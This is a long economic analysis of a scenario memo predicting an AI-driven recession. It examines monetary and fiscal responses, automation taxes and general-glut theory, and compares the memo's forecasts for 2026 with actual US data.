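A shortage of credit would also slow automation. Citrini assumes that companies pay for AI with the wages they save, so they can keep buying it during a crisis. But their suppliers increasingly borrow to build data centres. New borrowing paid for about 9% of capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026, according to Furman. If lenders pulled back, builders and equipment makers would lose work at once. Computing would then become scarcer and more expensive, giving companies less reason to replace more workers with AI. A financial crisis could therefore deepen the slump while slowing the cycle of layoffs and AI spending that Citrini says has no natural brake.

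## Whether interest rates and government payments could stop the fall

In a recession, central banks usually cut interest rates, while governments pay out more and collect less in tax. Neither response works in Citrini Research's memo. Rate cuts fail because AI, rather than tight credit, caused the slump, and Congress is still arguing over two bills in June 2028.

### The debate over general gluts

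Economists have disagreed since the early 19th century about whether a whole economy can lack buyers, a condition they called a general glut. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say thought it couldn't. In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, he reasoned that people produce things in order to buy other things. A finished product therefore "affords a market for other products to the full extent of its own value". Hatters might make too many hats, but only if the economy had made too little of something else. Say also thought sellers would not hold money for long, because it is useful only for buying things.

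Thomas Malthus argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1820) that people with large incomes may save too much. He accepted that their savings would be invested, but thought this made matters worse, because investment adds to the supply of goods while the savers buy fewer of them. Saving "pushed to excess", he wrote, would remove the motive to produce. Albrecht uses similar reasoning when he doubts that anyone would invest in AI if it had no paying customers.

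The Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi cared more about who receives the income. In *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819), he argued that machines could shrink the market for ordinary goods by taking away workers' pay. David Ricardo had written that a nation's net income mattered more than the size of its population. Sismondi replied by imagining a king who lives alone in England and turns a crank to make automata do all the country's work. The image closely resembles Citrini's cluster of chips in North Dakota, but it doesn't prove that demand must fall short, because there would be no glut if the king wanted everything the automata made.

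John Maynard Keynes identified the weak step in Say's argument in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Saving, he wrote, is "a decision not to have dinner to-day", but it doesn't come with an order for dinner next week. The cook loses a sale now, and no firm has a new reason to invest. Keynes argued that interest rates might not fall far enough for firms to borrow everything people save, because people can keep their savings as money. Say's followers had expected rates to fall that far. If they don't, output and incomes drop until people save only as much as firms invest, as on the island, where output fell from $100 to $80.

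If Keynes is right, a lack of buyers is possible but not inevitable. In the memo's scenario, much depends on whether interest rates could fall far enough that others would borrow and spend what the owners of AI save.

### Restoring spending and restoring earnings

Citrini says rate cuts can address "the financial engine" of the crisis but not the real economy. Quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower long-term interest rates, has the same limit, it says. Citrini argues that an AI agent could do the product manager's work for $200 a month even with rates at zero.

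A rate cut can raise spending even if it doesn't remove the cause of a slump. Lower rates make houses and factories cheaper to finance, raise share prices and usually weaken the dollar, which helps exporters. These effects don't depend on why spending fell. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the slump becomes a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed.

Restoring the product manager's earnings is much harder. No interest rate makes it worthwhile to pay her $180,000 for work that AI does for $2,400 a year. More spending would give her other jobs to choose from, and employers competing for staff might pay more than Uber does. But cheap credit also lowers the cost of building data centres, so it could speed up automation.

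Chen calls monetary policy insufficient but not useless, because it can stabilise demand for a while and prevent a credit crunch, but can't restore the labour share or create new tasks for people. Rate cuts can't restore the old salary of the woman in Citrini's example, but the example doesn't show that they can't restore spending.

Citrini's own figures include a drop in interest rates that could slow the economic decline. The yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months, starting around the end of 2026. If mortgage rates fell by the same amount, say from 6.3% to 5.2%, the monthly payment on a new 30-year loan of $600,000 would drop from about $3,710 to $3,290. Some people would buy homes they couldn't afford before, and homeowners with secure jobs could refinance and spend what they save.

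Lower interest rates might still do little to slow the fall. If investors also expected inflation to be 1.1 points lower, the real interest rate would not change. Lenders might add a larger margin for risk, and people who fear for their jobs may not want a mortgage, however low the rate.

### The lower limit on interest rates

Interest rates can't fall far below zero, because cash pays zero and people would withdraw their deposits to avoid a large charge. Several European central banks and the Bank of Japan set rates slightly below zero in the 2010s. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) stopped just above zero in 2008 and 2020.

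The limit matters when an economy would need a rate below it to return to full employment, which economists call a liquidity trap. Barro objects that Citrini never explains why higher productivity would lead to such a trap. One possible explanation is that AI shifts income to people who save more of it, while firms don't want to invest more. Fed governor Lisa Cook raised part of this argument two days after the note appeared. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she said that more inequality could reduce the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps employment at its maximum without adding to inflation. She thought AI investment might be raising the neutral rate for now.

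Expected inflation affects how soon rate cuts reach their limit. An interest rate of zero is a real rate of −2% if people expect prices to rise by 2% a year, but +1% if they expect AI to lower prices by 1% a year. The higher real rate discourages borrowing. The falling prices that the note's critics rely on would therefore support households' purchasing power but make rate cuts less effective.

The Fed held its benchmark rate at 3.5–3.75% in January 2026 after three consecutive cuts, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. It had cut the rate by about five percentage points in response to each of the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007, so a severe slump could leave it unable to cut further. Long-term rates have much more room to fall in Citrini's scenario, where the ten-year yield is 3.2%, compared with a low of about 0.5% in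 2020. Citrini doesn't give the Fed's own rate in the scenario, so it is unclear whether the Fed could still cut.

### What central bankers said in 2026

Several Fed officials doubted that they could fix unemployment caused by AI, though for a different reason than Citrini's. Cook described a productivity boom in which the economy grows strongly while some workers lose their jobs. Unemployment would then not be a sign of weak demand, so rate cuts might add to inflation without helping those workers much. She thought education and workforce programmes might suit the problem better.

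Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, made a similar point days before he left office. According to Hoodline's *Atlanta Fed Chief's Stark AI Warning* (2026), he said employers might permanently need fewer workers and warned against using aggressive rate cuts to lower unemployment "artificially".

In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), Governor Michael Barr described one scenario in which a "jobless boom" leaves many people "essentially unemployable", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible*. Barr opened the speech by saying that the labour market was stabilising, and he said the data so far suggested gradual adoption.

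These officials agree with Citrini that rate cuts may not restore displaced workers' earnings. But they were describing an economy with plenty of demand, whereas Citrini describes collapsing consumption and a threatened "deflationary spiral". Rate cuts would then carry little risk of inflation, so Cook's objection would mostly not apply.

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in 2026, has described both kinds of trouble. In October he said the path to AI's benefits might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). In November he set out three scenarios, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) described as illustrations, not forecasts:

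- Growth stays above its long-run average, the gains spread widely, and the economy remains close to full employment.
- Growth is just as strong, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- Returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall, the economy slows, and unemployment rises.

None of them matches Citrini's scenario, in which AI succeeds and total spending still falls. The second resembles the memo's account of 2026 but not its recession. The third includes a recession, but it happens because AI doesn't earn enough.

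The Fed's immediate problem in late 2026 was inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reported that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data-centre construction for faster price rises and signalled support for further rate increases, possibly as early as December. Warsh has argued that AI will lower inflation by making the economy more efficient. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called this a long-run bet, since AI was adding to inflation at the time. Higher rates would give the Fed more room to cut in a later slump, but officials worried about inflation might be slow to cut.

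### Tax revenue when pay becomes profit

Citrini describes federal revenue as "essentially a tax on human time". Individual income taxes provide about half of federal receipts, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate taxes less than a tenth. In the scenario, receipts in early 2028 are 12% below the official projection.

The product manager's case shows how the loss arises. If she is single, the government collects about $59,000 a year from her $180,000 salary, including the payroll tax her employer pays. After AI replaces her, the employer saves about $191,000 a year, and she pays roughly $9,000 in tax on her income from driving. The total tax the government collects then depends on what the employer does with the savings.

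| Use of the employer's saving | Yearly federal tax, including hers |
|---|---|
| Before she loses her job | $59,000 |
| Kept as profit and taxed at the full 21% | $49,000 |
| Spent on equipment, with the cost deducted at once | $9,000 |
| Passed on to households through lower prices | $9,000 |

The table leaves out tax on dividends and on the equipment maker's profits and staff, so the government would recover somewhat more than it shows. Still, lower prices, the outcome that helps consumers most, would help tax revenue least, because people don't pay income tax on the money they save when prices fall.

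The memo's 12% figure is plausible. If income and payroll taxes fell by 18%, as total pay does in the earlier arithmetic, federal receipts would drop by about 15% before the government collected any extra tax on profits.

The federal government can keep spending when its revenue falls, and lower tax bills even soften the slump. The product manager's pay falls by $135,000, but her income after tax falls by only about $98,000 because she owes less tax. Citrini accepts that the United States would not default, since it borrows in a currency it can create. Nearly all states, however, must balance their operating budgets, so when income tax receipts fall they have to cut spending or raise other taxes, which reduces demand further. In the memo, investors begin to fear defaults by states that depend on income tax.

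### Unemployment insurance for a high earner

Unemployment benefits replace little of a high salary. California, where Salesforce is based, pays at most $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks. The product manager would receive $11,700 during her six-month search, or 13% of the $90,000 she would have earned.

Her benefits would end when she started driving, because the programme insures people only against having no work. She would still be earning $135,000 a year less than before. Citrini is right that existing benefits were designed for workers who will find comparable jobs. In a slump where most displaced people quickly take badly paid work, benefit payments might rise surprisingly little.

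Congress can expand unemployment benefits quickly. In 2020 it added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit and extended payments to self-employed people such as Uber drivers. With that supplement, the product manager would have received 30% of her old salary while she was out of work, but she would still have lost the benefit once she was driving full-time for $45,000 a year.

Wage insurance would fill this gap by paying part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages. If it covered half, she would receive $67,500 a year, bringing her total income to $112,500. Voters might resist paying that much to someone whose income would then be well above what most workers earn.

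### The memo's two bills and the speed of Congress

The memo's fictional politicians are considering two proposals. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers directly, funded by borrowing and a tax on AI inference, the computing a model does to answer a request or carry out a task. The Shared AI Prosperity Act would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and use those returns to pay households a dividend. Citrini describes it as a cross between a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and a royalty on AI output.

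Neither bill has passed by 30 June 2028. The right calls the payments Marxism and warns that a tax on computing would help China. The left suspects that AI companies are writing the tax to suit themselves. Citrini adds that the coming presidential election is making agreement harder.

Congress acted much faster in the last two major crises.

| Crisis | Starting point | Stimulus law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
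| 2008 | Recession begins, December 2007 | February 2008 | 2 months |
| 2008–2009 | Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | February 2009 | 5 months |
| 2020 | National emergency, 13 March | 27 March | 2 weeks |
| The memo | Markets crash, November 2027 | None by 30 June 2028 | At least 7 months |

Congress's delay in the memo is even longer if we count from the start of the recession in early 2027. By June 2028 unemployment has risen above its 2009 peak of 10.0%, and Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive plan. The election doesn't explain the delay well, because Congress acted in both 2008 and 2020, which were also presidential election years.

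Citrini's case is stronger for lasting measures. The payments of 2008 and 2020 were temporary, and Congress could borrow the money without deciding who would eventually pay. A permanent dividend from AI companies would create clear losers with the means to lobby against it. A shock that builds over a year also creates less urgency than a pandemic or a bank failure. So it is believable that the two bills would stall, but not that Congress would send no emergency payments while it argued about them.

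### How large the payments would have to be

In the earlier arithmetic, a ten-point fall in the labour share opened a spending gap of 5% of output. If the government borrows a dollar and pays it to people who spend 85 cents of it, closing the gap takes payments of about 5.9% of output:

5 ÷ 0.85 = 5.9.

The payments come to nearly $2 trillion a year. If the government takes the money from owners instead, they cut their spending by 35 cents for each dollar they lose. Each dollar then adds only 50 cents to consumption, so the payments must equal 10% of output.

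The government has borrowed more than this before, when its deficit reached about 15% of GDP in 2020. But it would have to keep making these payments for as long as the gap lasted, on top of a deficit that was already about 6% of GDP in 2025. It might find lenders more easily than one would expect for such a large amount, because the gap exists only if owners are saving money that companies don't want to invest, and owners could lend that money to the government. If demand were already strong, as in Cook's example, the same payments would mainly raise prices.

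Payments on this scale could restore total spending and still leave displaced professionals much poorer. $2 trillion divided equally among all American adults is a little over $7,000 each, which would replace about 5% of what the product manager had lost.

### Chen's result on delay

Chen argues that the speed of the payments matters as well as their size. In his model, the depth of the crisis is proportional to

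the fall in the labour share − the transfers in place,

and the transfers respond to conditions some time earlier. If displacement is speeding up, payments based on last year's conditions are always too small. In his rapid scenario, transfers of 10% of output after half a year keep the labour share above 40%. Transfers of 3% that arrive after more than two years allow it to fall by more than 40%, which from a start of 56% would leave it below 34%.

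This comparison changes both the size and the timing of the transfers, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from delay. Chen separates the two effects in further simulations. In these, the crisis deepens roughly in proportion to the delay, and added delay deepens it more when transfers are small.

His estimates of how long each kind of policy takes are easier to check:

- Automatic payments such as existing unemployment benefits take up to half a year.
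- Interest rate changes take a few weeks to half a year.
- New transfers and taxes take one to three years.
- Retraining and shorter working weeks take three to ten years.

Chen concludes that only the first two would arrive in time if AI advanced rapidly. His time range for new transfers seems reasonable for a sovereign wealth fund but much too long for emergency cheques. In 2020, the first payments reached households about a month after the president declared a national emergency.

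### Remedies in the layoff model

Government payments can replace lost demand without changing how many jobs companies automate. In the model in Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm automates too many jobs because its competitors lose most of the sales that its layoffs eliminate. A basic income paid equally to everyone raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however many jobs the firm automates. It doesn't change how much a firm saves or how many sales it loses from its next layoff, so the 100 firms in the earlier example still automate about 70% of their jobs.

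A tax on profits doesn't change a firm's decision to automate either. If the government takes 30% of profits, the firm keeps 70% of what it saves by automating and bears 70% of the cost, so the most profitable choice stays the same. This holds only if firms can deduct all their costs.

Giving workers shares in their employers barely changes how many jobs firms automate. Even if the 100 firms gave workers all their profits, they would automate 69.3% of jobs instead of 69.7%. The effect is small because workers spend only half their income in the sector, and almost all of that goes to firms other than their employer.

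Wage insurance reduces the sales lost from each layoff, so the same amount of automation does less harm, although firms would still automate about 70% of their jobs.

Only an automation tax closes the gap completely. Each firm already bears *ℓ*/*N* of the sales it destroys, where *ℓ* is the demand loss per job and *N* the number of firms. The tax charges it for the rest:

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

In the example, the tax is $35,000 × 0.99, or $34,650 per automated job. A firm that saves $70,000 by automating a job keeps $35,000 after paying the tax and losing $350 of its own sales. It stops automating when the next job would cost $35,000 to convert, which happens once 35% of jobs are automated.

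Falk and Tsoukalas stress that their result does not apply to every form of basic income, and a basic income could work well against Citrini's spiral. Payments that keep sales up would remove the pressure that drives the spiral, even if firms kept automating work that was already profitable to automate. The table compares what each measure could do.

| Measure | Total spending | Displaced workers' income | Incentive to automate |
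|---|---|---|---|
| Lower interest rates | Higher, unless the lower limit binds | Little direct help | May rise |
| Basic income | Higher | Small part replaced | Unchanged |
| Profit tax paid out to households | Higher, but by less per dollar | Depends on who is paid | Unchanged |
| Wage insurance | Higher | Large part replaced | Almost unchanged |
| Automation tax | Falls less, because firms lay off fewer people | Replaced only if they receive the revenue | Lower |

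If the government returned the automation tax's revenue to the firms, their combined profit would be as high as possible. If it kept the money, the firms would be about $6,000 per job worse off than if nobody had automated, so they would have good reason to oppose the tax.

If displaced workers received the tax revenue, each layoff would reduce sales by less, so a smaller tax would be needed. By the model's formula, the tax would settle at about $23,000 per job, and firms would automate about 47% of jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend part of the revenue on retraining, because generous payments could weaken people's incentive to look for better work.

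### Objections to taxing automation

The right tax depends on how much pay displaced workers recover, which nobody knows in advance. The table uses the same 100 firms.

| Share of old pay recovered | Tax per automated job | Jobs automated under the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $34,650 | 35% |
| 60% | $19,800 | 50% |
| 80% | $9,900 | 60% |
| 100% | $0 | 70% |
| 110% | −$4,950 (a subsidy) | 75% |

If displaced workers moved into better jobs, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation. Falk and Tsoukalas consider such moves unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses. They also point out that a tax on automation needn't be exact. The waste grows with the square of the excess automation, so half the correct tax would remove about three-quarters of the waste.

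A tax authority would also have to count automated jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and companies' purchases of AI, which a government can demand to see. That might work for a bank that dismisses half its call-centre staff, but counting is much harder when a company stops hiring, as employers of young programmers seem to have done. A new company that has used AI from the start has no displaced workers to count. If it didn't have to pay the tax, it could more easily take customers from older companies that still employed people.

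Companies could also move the automated work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore see a case for international agreements, or for import charges like those some governments use alongside carbon taxes.

A more basic objection is that an automation tax would slow productivity growth. In their main model, AI produces no more than the workers it replaces, so customers lose nothing if the tax slows its adoption. If AI produces more than those workers, customers would lose some of the cheaper goods that Barro describes. The tax could also reduce spending on data centres, which might help make up for lost consumption. Introducing it during a slump could therefore make the slump worse at first.

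The computing tax in Citrini's Transition Economy Act would be easier to collect, because a few large companies sell most AI computing. But it would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs, and at the memo's prices it would have little effect. A 100% tax would raise the cost of the agent that replaced the product manager from $200 to $400 a month. Her employer would still save more than $175,000 a year, and the government would collect $2,400 a year towards replacing the $135,000 in annual income she had lost.

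## The scenario's dated events compared with US data for 2026

Citrini Research's memo sets the recession and the crash in 2027, but it also includes many details about 2026 that readers can now check. The table compares those details with the US data available by 5 December 2026. The actual figures for nominal GDP, real wages and unemployed people per opening are rough estimates.

| Item | The memo's 2026 | Actual 2026 |
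|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 in October | Near 8,000 | Record close of 7,818.93 on 6 October |
| Nasdaq in October | Above 30,000 | Composite index at 27,599.79 on 6 October, also a record |
| Nominal GDP growth, annual rate | Middle to high single digits | About 5% in the second quarter and 7% in the third |
| Productivity growth | Fastest since the 1950s | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter |
| Real wages | Falling for most of the year | Probably little changed |
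| Job openings in October | Below 5.5 million | 7.74 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| ServiceNow's third quarter | Growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14%; 15% of staff laid off | Revenue up 20.5%; slower contract growth forecast |
| ServiceNow's shares after the results | Down 18% | Down 26.9% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 4.3%, about to fall to 3.2% | About 5.3% in early October |

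The memo came close on share prices and nominal growth. It was far off on job openings, productivity and interest rates.

### Growth, share prices and interest rates

The S&P 500's record close (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026) was 2.3% short of 8,000. Choe's *US stocks rise to a new record* (2026) noted that the index had climbed 23% since late March despite a war with Iran, high oil prices and worsening inflation. Investors expected profits to keep growing. The rising market fits the memo, where AI raises profits before it hurts consumers, but it fits equally well with forecasts that AI would enrich companies without causing a slump.

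Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the government's revised estimate for the third. Core consumer inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.0% in the figures published in September. Adding 3% for inflation gives nominal growth of roughly 5% and 7%, in line with the memo. But inflation accounts for more than half of the first figure and over 40% of the second, whereas Citrini describes a boom driven by productivity.

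Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is at the low end of its range over the past two years. To be the fastest since the 1950s, growth would have to beat years such as 2002, when productivity rose by more than 4%. If AI had let companies cut 1% of all US workers without losing output, that would have added about a percentage point to productivity growth. The total shows no gain that large, although gains at a few companies could easily be too small to affect it noticeably.

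In the memo, bond yields fall because investors foresee weak consumption. Actual yields have risen. The ten-year yield fell no lower than 5.28% on 6 October, and the 30-year yield was near levels last seen in 2002. *Past Peak Nominal GDP Growth* (Elliott, 2026) said at the end of October that investors had spent much of the second half of the year expecting a long boom in nominal growth, but that new growth data and AI-related company results were calling those hopes into question. Traders were still weighing another Federal Reserve rate increase in October, although they had become less sure of one, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

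The memo's fall in yields begins only around the end of 2026, so it could still happen, but it would start from a level about a percentage point higher. If mortgage rates were also a point higher than the 6.3% in the earlier example, the monthly payment on a new $600,000 loan would be about $4,110 instead of $3,710. Private loans to companies usually have floating rates, so rate increases by the Federal Reserve also raise software companies' interest bills. If many of these companies default in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the damage AI caused.

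### The labour share and real wages

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. This low share is the best evidence for the early part of Citrini's argument, in which output grows faster than pay.

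This 49.6% and the memo's 56% for 2024 measure the labour share differently, so the gap of more than six points between them doesn't show that the share has fallen by that much. Chen identifies 56% as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for nonfarm businesses. That measure counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay and leaves out government and farms. The 49.6% covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay.

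On the whole-economy measure, Varghese put the share at just over 50% early in 2026, so the recent fall is probably a point or less. A proportional fall of 18%, as in the memo, would take this share to between 41% and 42%.

The same confusion weakens the Kalshi contract on the "Citrini scenario". Its 50% threshold for the labour share sounds close to the memo's 46%, but the share was already near 50%, and the third-quarter figure is below 50%.

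AI needn't be the main reason for the decline. High oil prices increase the income of oil producers, who employ few people for each dollar they earn, and profits can rise for many other reasons. Edlich and Slok estimate that the wages lost to AI amount to less than 0.1% of GDP, which would explain only a small part of even a one-point fall.

The labour share also gives a rough check on real wages, since

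growth in real pay per hour ≈ growth in output per hour + growth in the labour share.

Output per hour rose 2.1%, so real pay per hour fell only if the labour share fell by more than 2.1% of its level. That would require a share above about 50.7% a year earlier. The figure for that date, "just over 50%", could be slightly above or below 50.7%, so real pay probably changed by less than 1% either way. This calculation adjusts pay for the prices of what US businesses produce. Workers' purchasing power may have done worse, because they also buy imported goods and petrol. But a fall in real wages caused by oil prices would not support Citrini's account of AI or the idea that displaced professionals are pushing down other people's pay.

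### Jobs and layoffs

Employers had 7.739 million job openings in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). That is 41% more than the memo's 5.5 million. Openings equalled 4.6% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, the highest rate since May 2024 and up from a low of 4% in December 2025. About 7 million people were unemployed, slightly fewer than the number of openings.

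The memo's numbers imply a much weaker labor market than the actual one. With 1.7 unemployed people for each of 5.5 million openings, about 9.4 million people would be out of work, an unemployment rate of roughly 5.5%. The actual rate in October was 4.1%.

White-collar openings are the more direct test, since Citrini expected them to collapse while openings in construction, health care and trades held steady. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell by 56,000. However, this is one month of preliminary data, and hires fell by 104,000 to 5.365 million in the same month.

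The layoff data is harder to reconcile with the memo's scenario. Employers laid off or discharged 1% of workers in October, a rate near historic lows. The memo's account of 2026 begins with layoffs, and the rest of the spiral depends on them.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off about 1% of workers each month, or around 1.6 million people, so AI accounts for about 0.3% of layoffs by this count. The 208,000 layoffs equal about an eighth of the 1.6 million white-collar jobs lost in Citrini's example of a 2% decline.

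A count based on company announcements can be too high or too low. Managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than weak sales. They may also keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, and the count leaves out graduates whom companies decided not to hire. Even if the true number were five times as large, it would be only about 1.5% of layoffs.

Goldman also estimated that construction employment related to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. That is more than all the layoffs in its count, and it supports the critics' point that AI spending creates work. But few laid-off marketing managers can become electricians, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. The figure is therefore better evidence that AI spending supports total demand than that displaced professionals find comparable work.

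In the latest jobs report, payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected 80,000 new jobs, and unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A loss of 6,000 out of about 159 million jobs is far smaller than the survey's margin of error, which is more than 100,000, so it amounts to a month without growth. Unemployment can fall in the same month because it comes from a separate survey of households, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

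In late 2026, few people are losing their jobs and employers are hiring at a modest rate. Only 2.1% of workers quit in October, slightly fewer than the month before, which suggests that people aren't confident of finding something better. This looks more like the hiring freeze that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers than like the layoffs in the memo. If hiring remained modest, displaced workers could have trouble finding new jobs in 2027.

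### ServiceNow's third quarter

In the memo, ServiceNow loses sales to AI and responds by automating. The real company reported revenue of $4.11 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 20.5% from a year earlier. Growth in the same quarter of 2025 was 22%, according to ServiceNow (2025).

ServiceNow's shares still fell by 26.9% the next day, more than in the memo. Phillips (2026) explained in *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* that investors were reacting mainly to a forecast. The value of contracts due to produce revenue over the next 12 months had grown by 20.5%, and the company expected growth of 18.5% in the fourth quarter. By 17 November the shares had lost 38% since the results.

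The memo's slowdown from 23% to 14% is in the growth of *new* contract value, which swings more than growth in the total. Suppose a company's contracts grow from $100 million to $120 million in one year. If it adds 23% more new business the next year, it adds $24.6 million and the total grows by 20.5%. If it adds only 14% more, it adds $22.8 million and the total grows by 19%. The slowdown ServiceNow actually forecast is therefore about as large as the one Citrini invented, though the memo's figures sound much worse.

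Unlike in the scenario, ServiceNow did not report a 15% cut in staff. Its operating margin dropped from 17% to 9.5%, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributed this to the cost of acquisitions. The acquired businesses may also have contributed some of the revenue growth. ServiceNow, which sells AI as well as competing with it, raised its target for new AI contracts this year to $1.7 billion, about a tenth of its expected subscription revenue.

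In Citrini Research's scenario, the boards of software companies demand cuts after the companies' shares have fallen by 40–60%. The fall in ServiceNow's shares is now close to that range, so the company's decisions over the next year will be a small test of the claim that threatened companies fire people to buy AI. Those decisions can't yet test the stronger claim that falling sales cause automation, because ServiceNow's sales are still rising.

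### Consumer spending, software loans and mortgages

Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter, so the spiral's second step, a fall in total consumption, hasn't happened. In the memo, well-paid households lead the decline, but in Zandi's estimates, spending grew only among the top fifth of households. His figures end in March, but record share prices since then will have helped the same households.

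The low layoff rate is stronger evidence against Citrini's scenario than the growth in spending is. In the memo, laid-off professionals live on savings at first, and those who still have jobs become cautious only around February 2027. If companies had dismissed large numbers of professionals in early 2026, the layoff rate would therefore have risen months before consumption fell.

The memo's financial stress also begins after 2026. Moody's first large downgrade of software debt comes in April 2027, and defaults follow from the third quarter, so a calm 2026 would be consistent with the scenario. Withdrawal requests at private credit funds in 2026 measure how worried investors are about software companies, not how many of those companies have stopped paying their debts.

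Mortgages are even less of a test so far, because prime borrowers in the memo keep paying through 2027. The distress the Federal Reserve reported in May was among recent buyers with small deposits, and may have nothing to do with AI.

### Chen's eleven predictions

Chen lists eleven predictions with a condition for rejecting each, so his version of the argument is easier to test than the memo's. Several of the conditions run to the end of 2028, six months after the date on the memo.

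| Prediction | Chen would reject it if | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises or wages stagnate in occupations exposed to AI | Their wages grow faster or their unemployment is lower than in other occupations through 2028 | Mixed |
| Software sold per user loses ground | Existing customers' spending stays above 110% of the year before, and per-user pricing persists | Open |
| Employers demand more credentials for exposed jobs | Requirements fall | Open |
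| Consumption falls mainly among high earners | It falls evenly, or mainly among low earners | No overall fall |
| Private loans to software companies come under stress | Defaults stay below historical rates, and private and public valuations within two percentage points, through 2028 | Open |
| The velocity of money falls while GDP grows | Velocity holds steady or rises | Open |
| AI improves too fast for new tasks to keep up | Benchmark scores level off, or fewer than 20% of firms use AI, through 2028 | AI still improving fast |
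| Prices in exposed sectors fall too little to make up for lost pay | Prices there fall by more than pay does | Open |
| New kinds of work don't replace lost work | Jobs that complement AI absorb workers at historical rates | Open |
| Cheaper payment methods squeeze card fees | Stablecoins stay below 5% of card volume, and fees are stable, through 2028 | Below 4% in 2025 |
| Prime borrowers in technology cities miss mortgage payments | Their delinquency rate is at or below the national average | Open |

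The conditions on software customers, software loans and stablecoins are the most precise because they include numbers. A software company meets the 110% condition if customers who paid it $100 million last year pay more than $110 million this year. ServiceNow's growth doesn't show whether Chen's condition is met, because revenue also comes from new customers and acquisitions, and the condition concerns the typical listed software company.

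The stablecoin threshold is precise but perhaps too low. Chen puts stablecoin payments at about $390 billion in 2025 and card payments at more than $10 trillion. Stablecoins could pass 5% of card payments by growing about 30%, which would hardly threaten the card companies.

Two other conditions have logical problems. The prediction about exposed occupations succeeds if either unemployment or wages get worse, but Chen would reject it if either did better than in other occupations. The same year's data could therefore both confirm and refute it. Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth in exposed occupations, while the Stanford institute SIEPR found that unemployment had risen slightly less there. Professionals also tend to have lower unemployment than other workers, with or without AI, so comparing the change in unemployment would be fairer than comparing its level.

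The mortgage condition has a similar flaw if "national average" means all borrowers. Suppose 0.1% of prime borrowers in San Francisco are seriously behind on their payments, against 1% of borrowers nationwide. If the San Francisco rate rose to 0.5%, five times as many prime borrowers there would be seriously behind, yet under Chen's condition this would count as evidence against him. Comparing them with prime borrowers elsewhere would avoid the problem.

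The data for checking the prediction about AI's progress are also easy to misread. Chen would track that progress partly through SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but OpenAI said in February that the most widely used version was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Scores on such a test can level off even while AI keeps improving.

### How much a year of data can settle

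Even on the latest possible dates, the memo's recession would require GDP growth to fall from 4.3% to below zero in two quarters. That would be abrupt but not unheard of. US GDP was still growing in the last quarter of 2007, as the worst recession since the 1930s began.

The memo is only a scenario, so a wrong figure for job openings doesn't refute it. The same events could begin a year or two later. But the absence of mass layoffs makes the published timetable much less likely, because the memo's consumers can't lose their incomes in 2027 unless companies start laying them off in large numbers very soon.

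How far this should lower the odds depends on how often such a crisis would follow a year like 2026. Suppose the scenario's probability was 12% in February, within van Geelen's range, and that the job market would look this healthy in three out of four cases where no crisis was coming, but in only one out of four where it was. The probability then falls to

(0.12 × 0.25) / (0.12 × 0.25 + 0.88 × 0.75) ≈ 4%.

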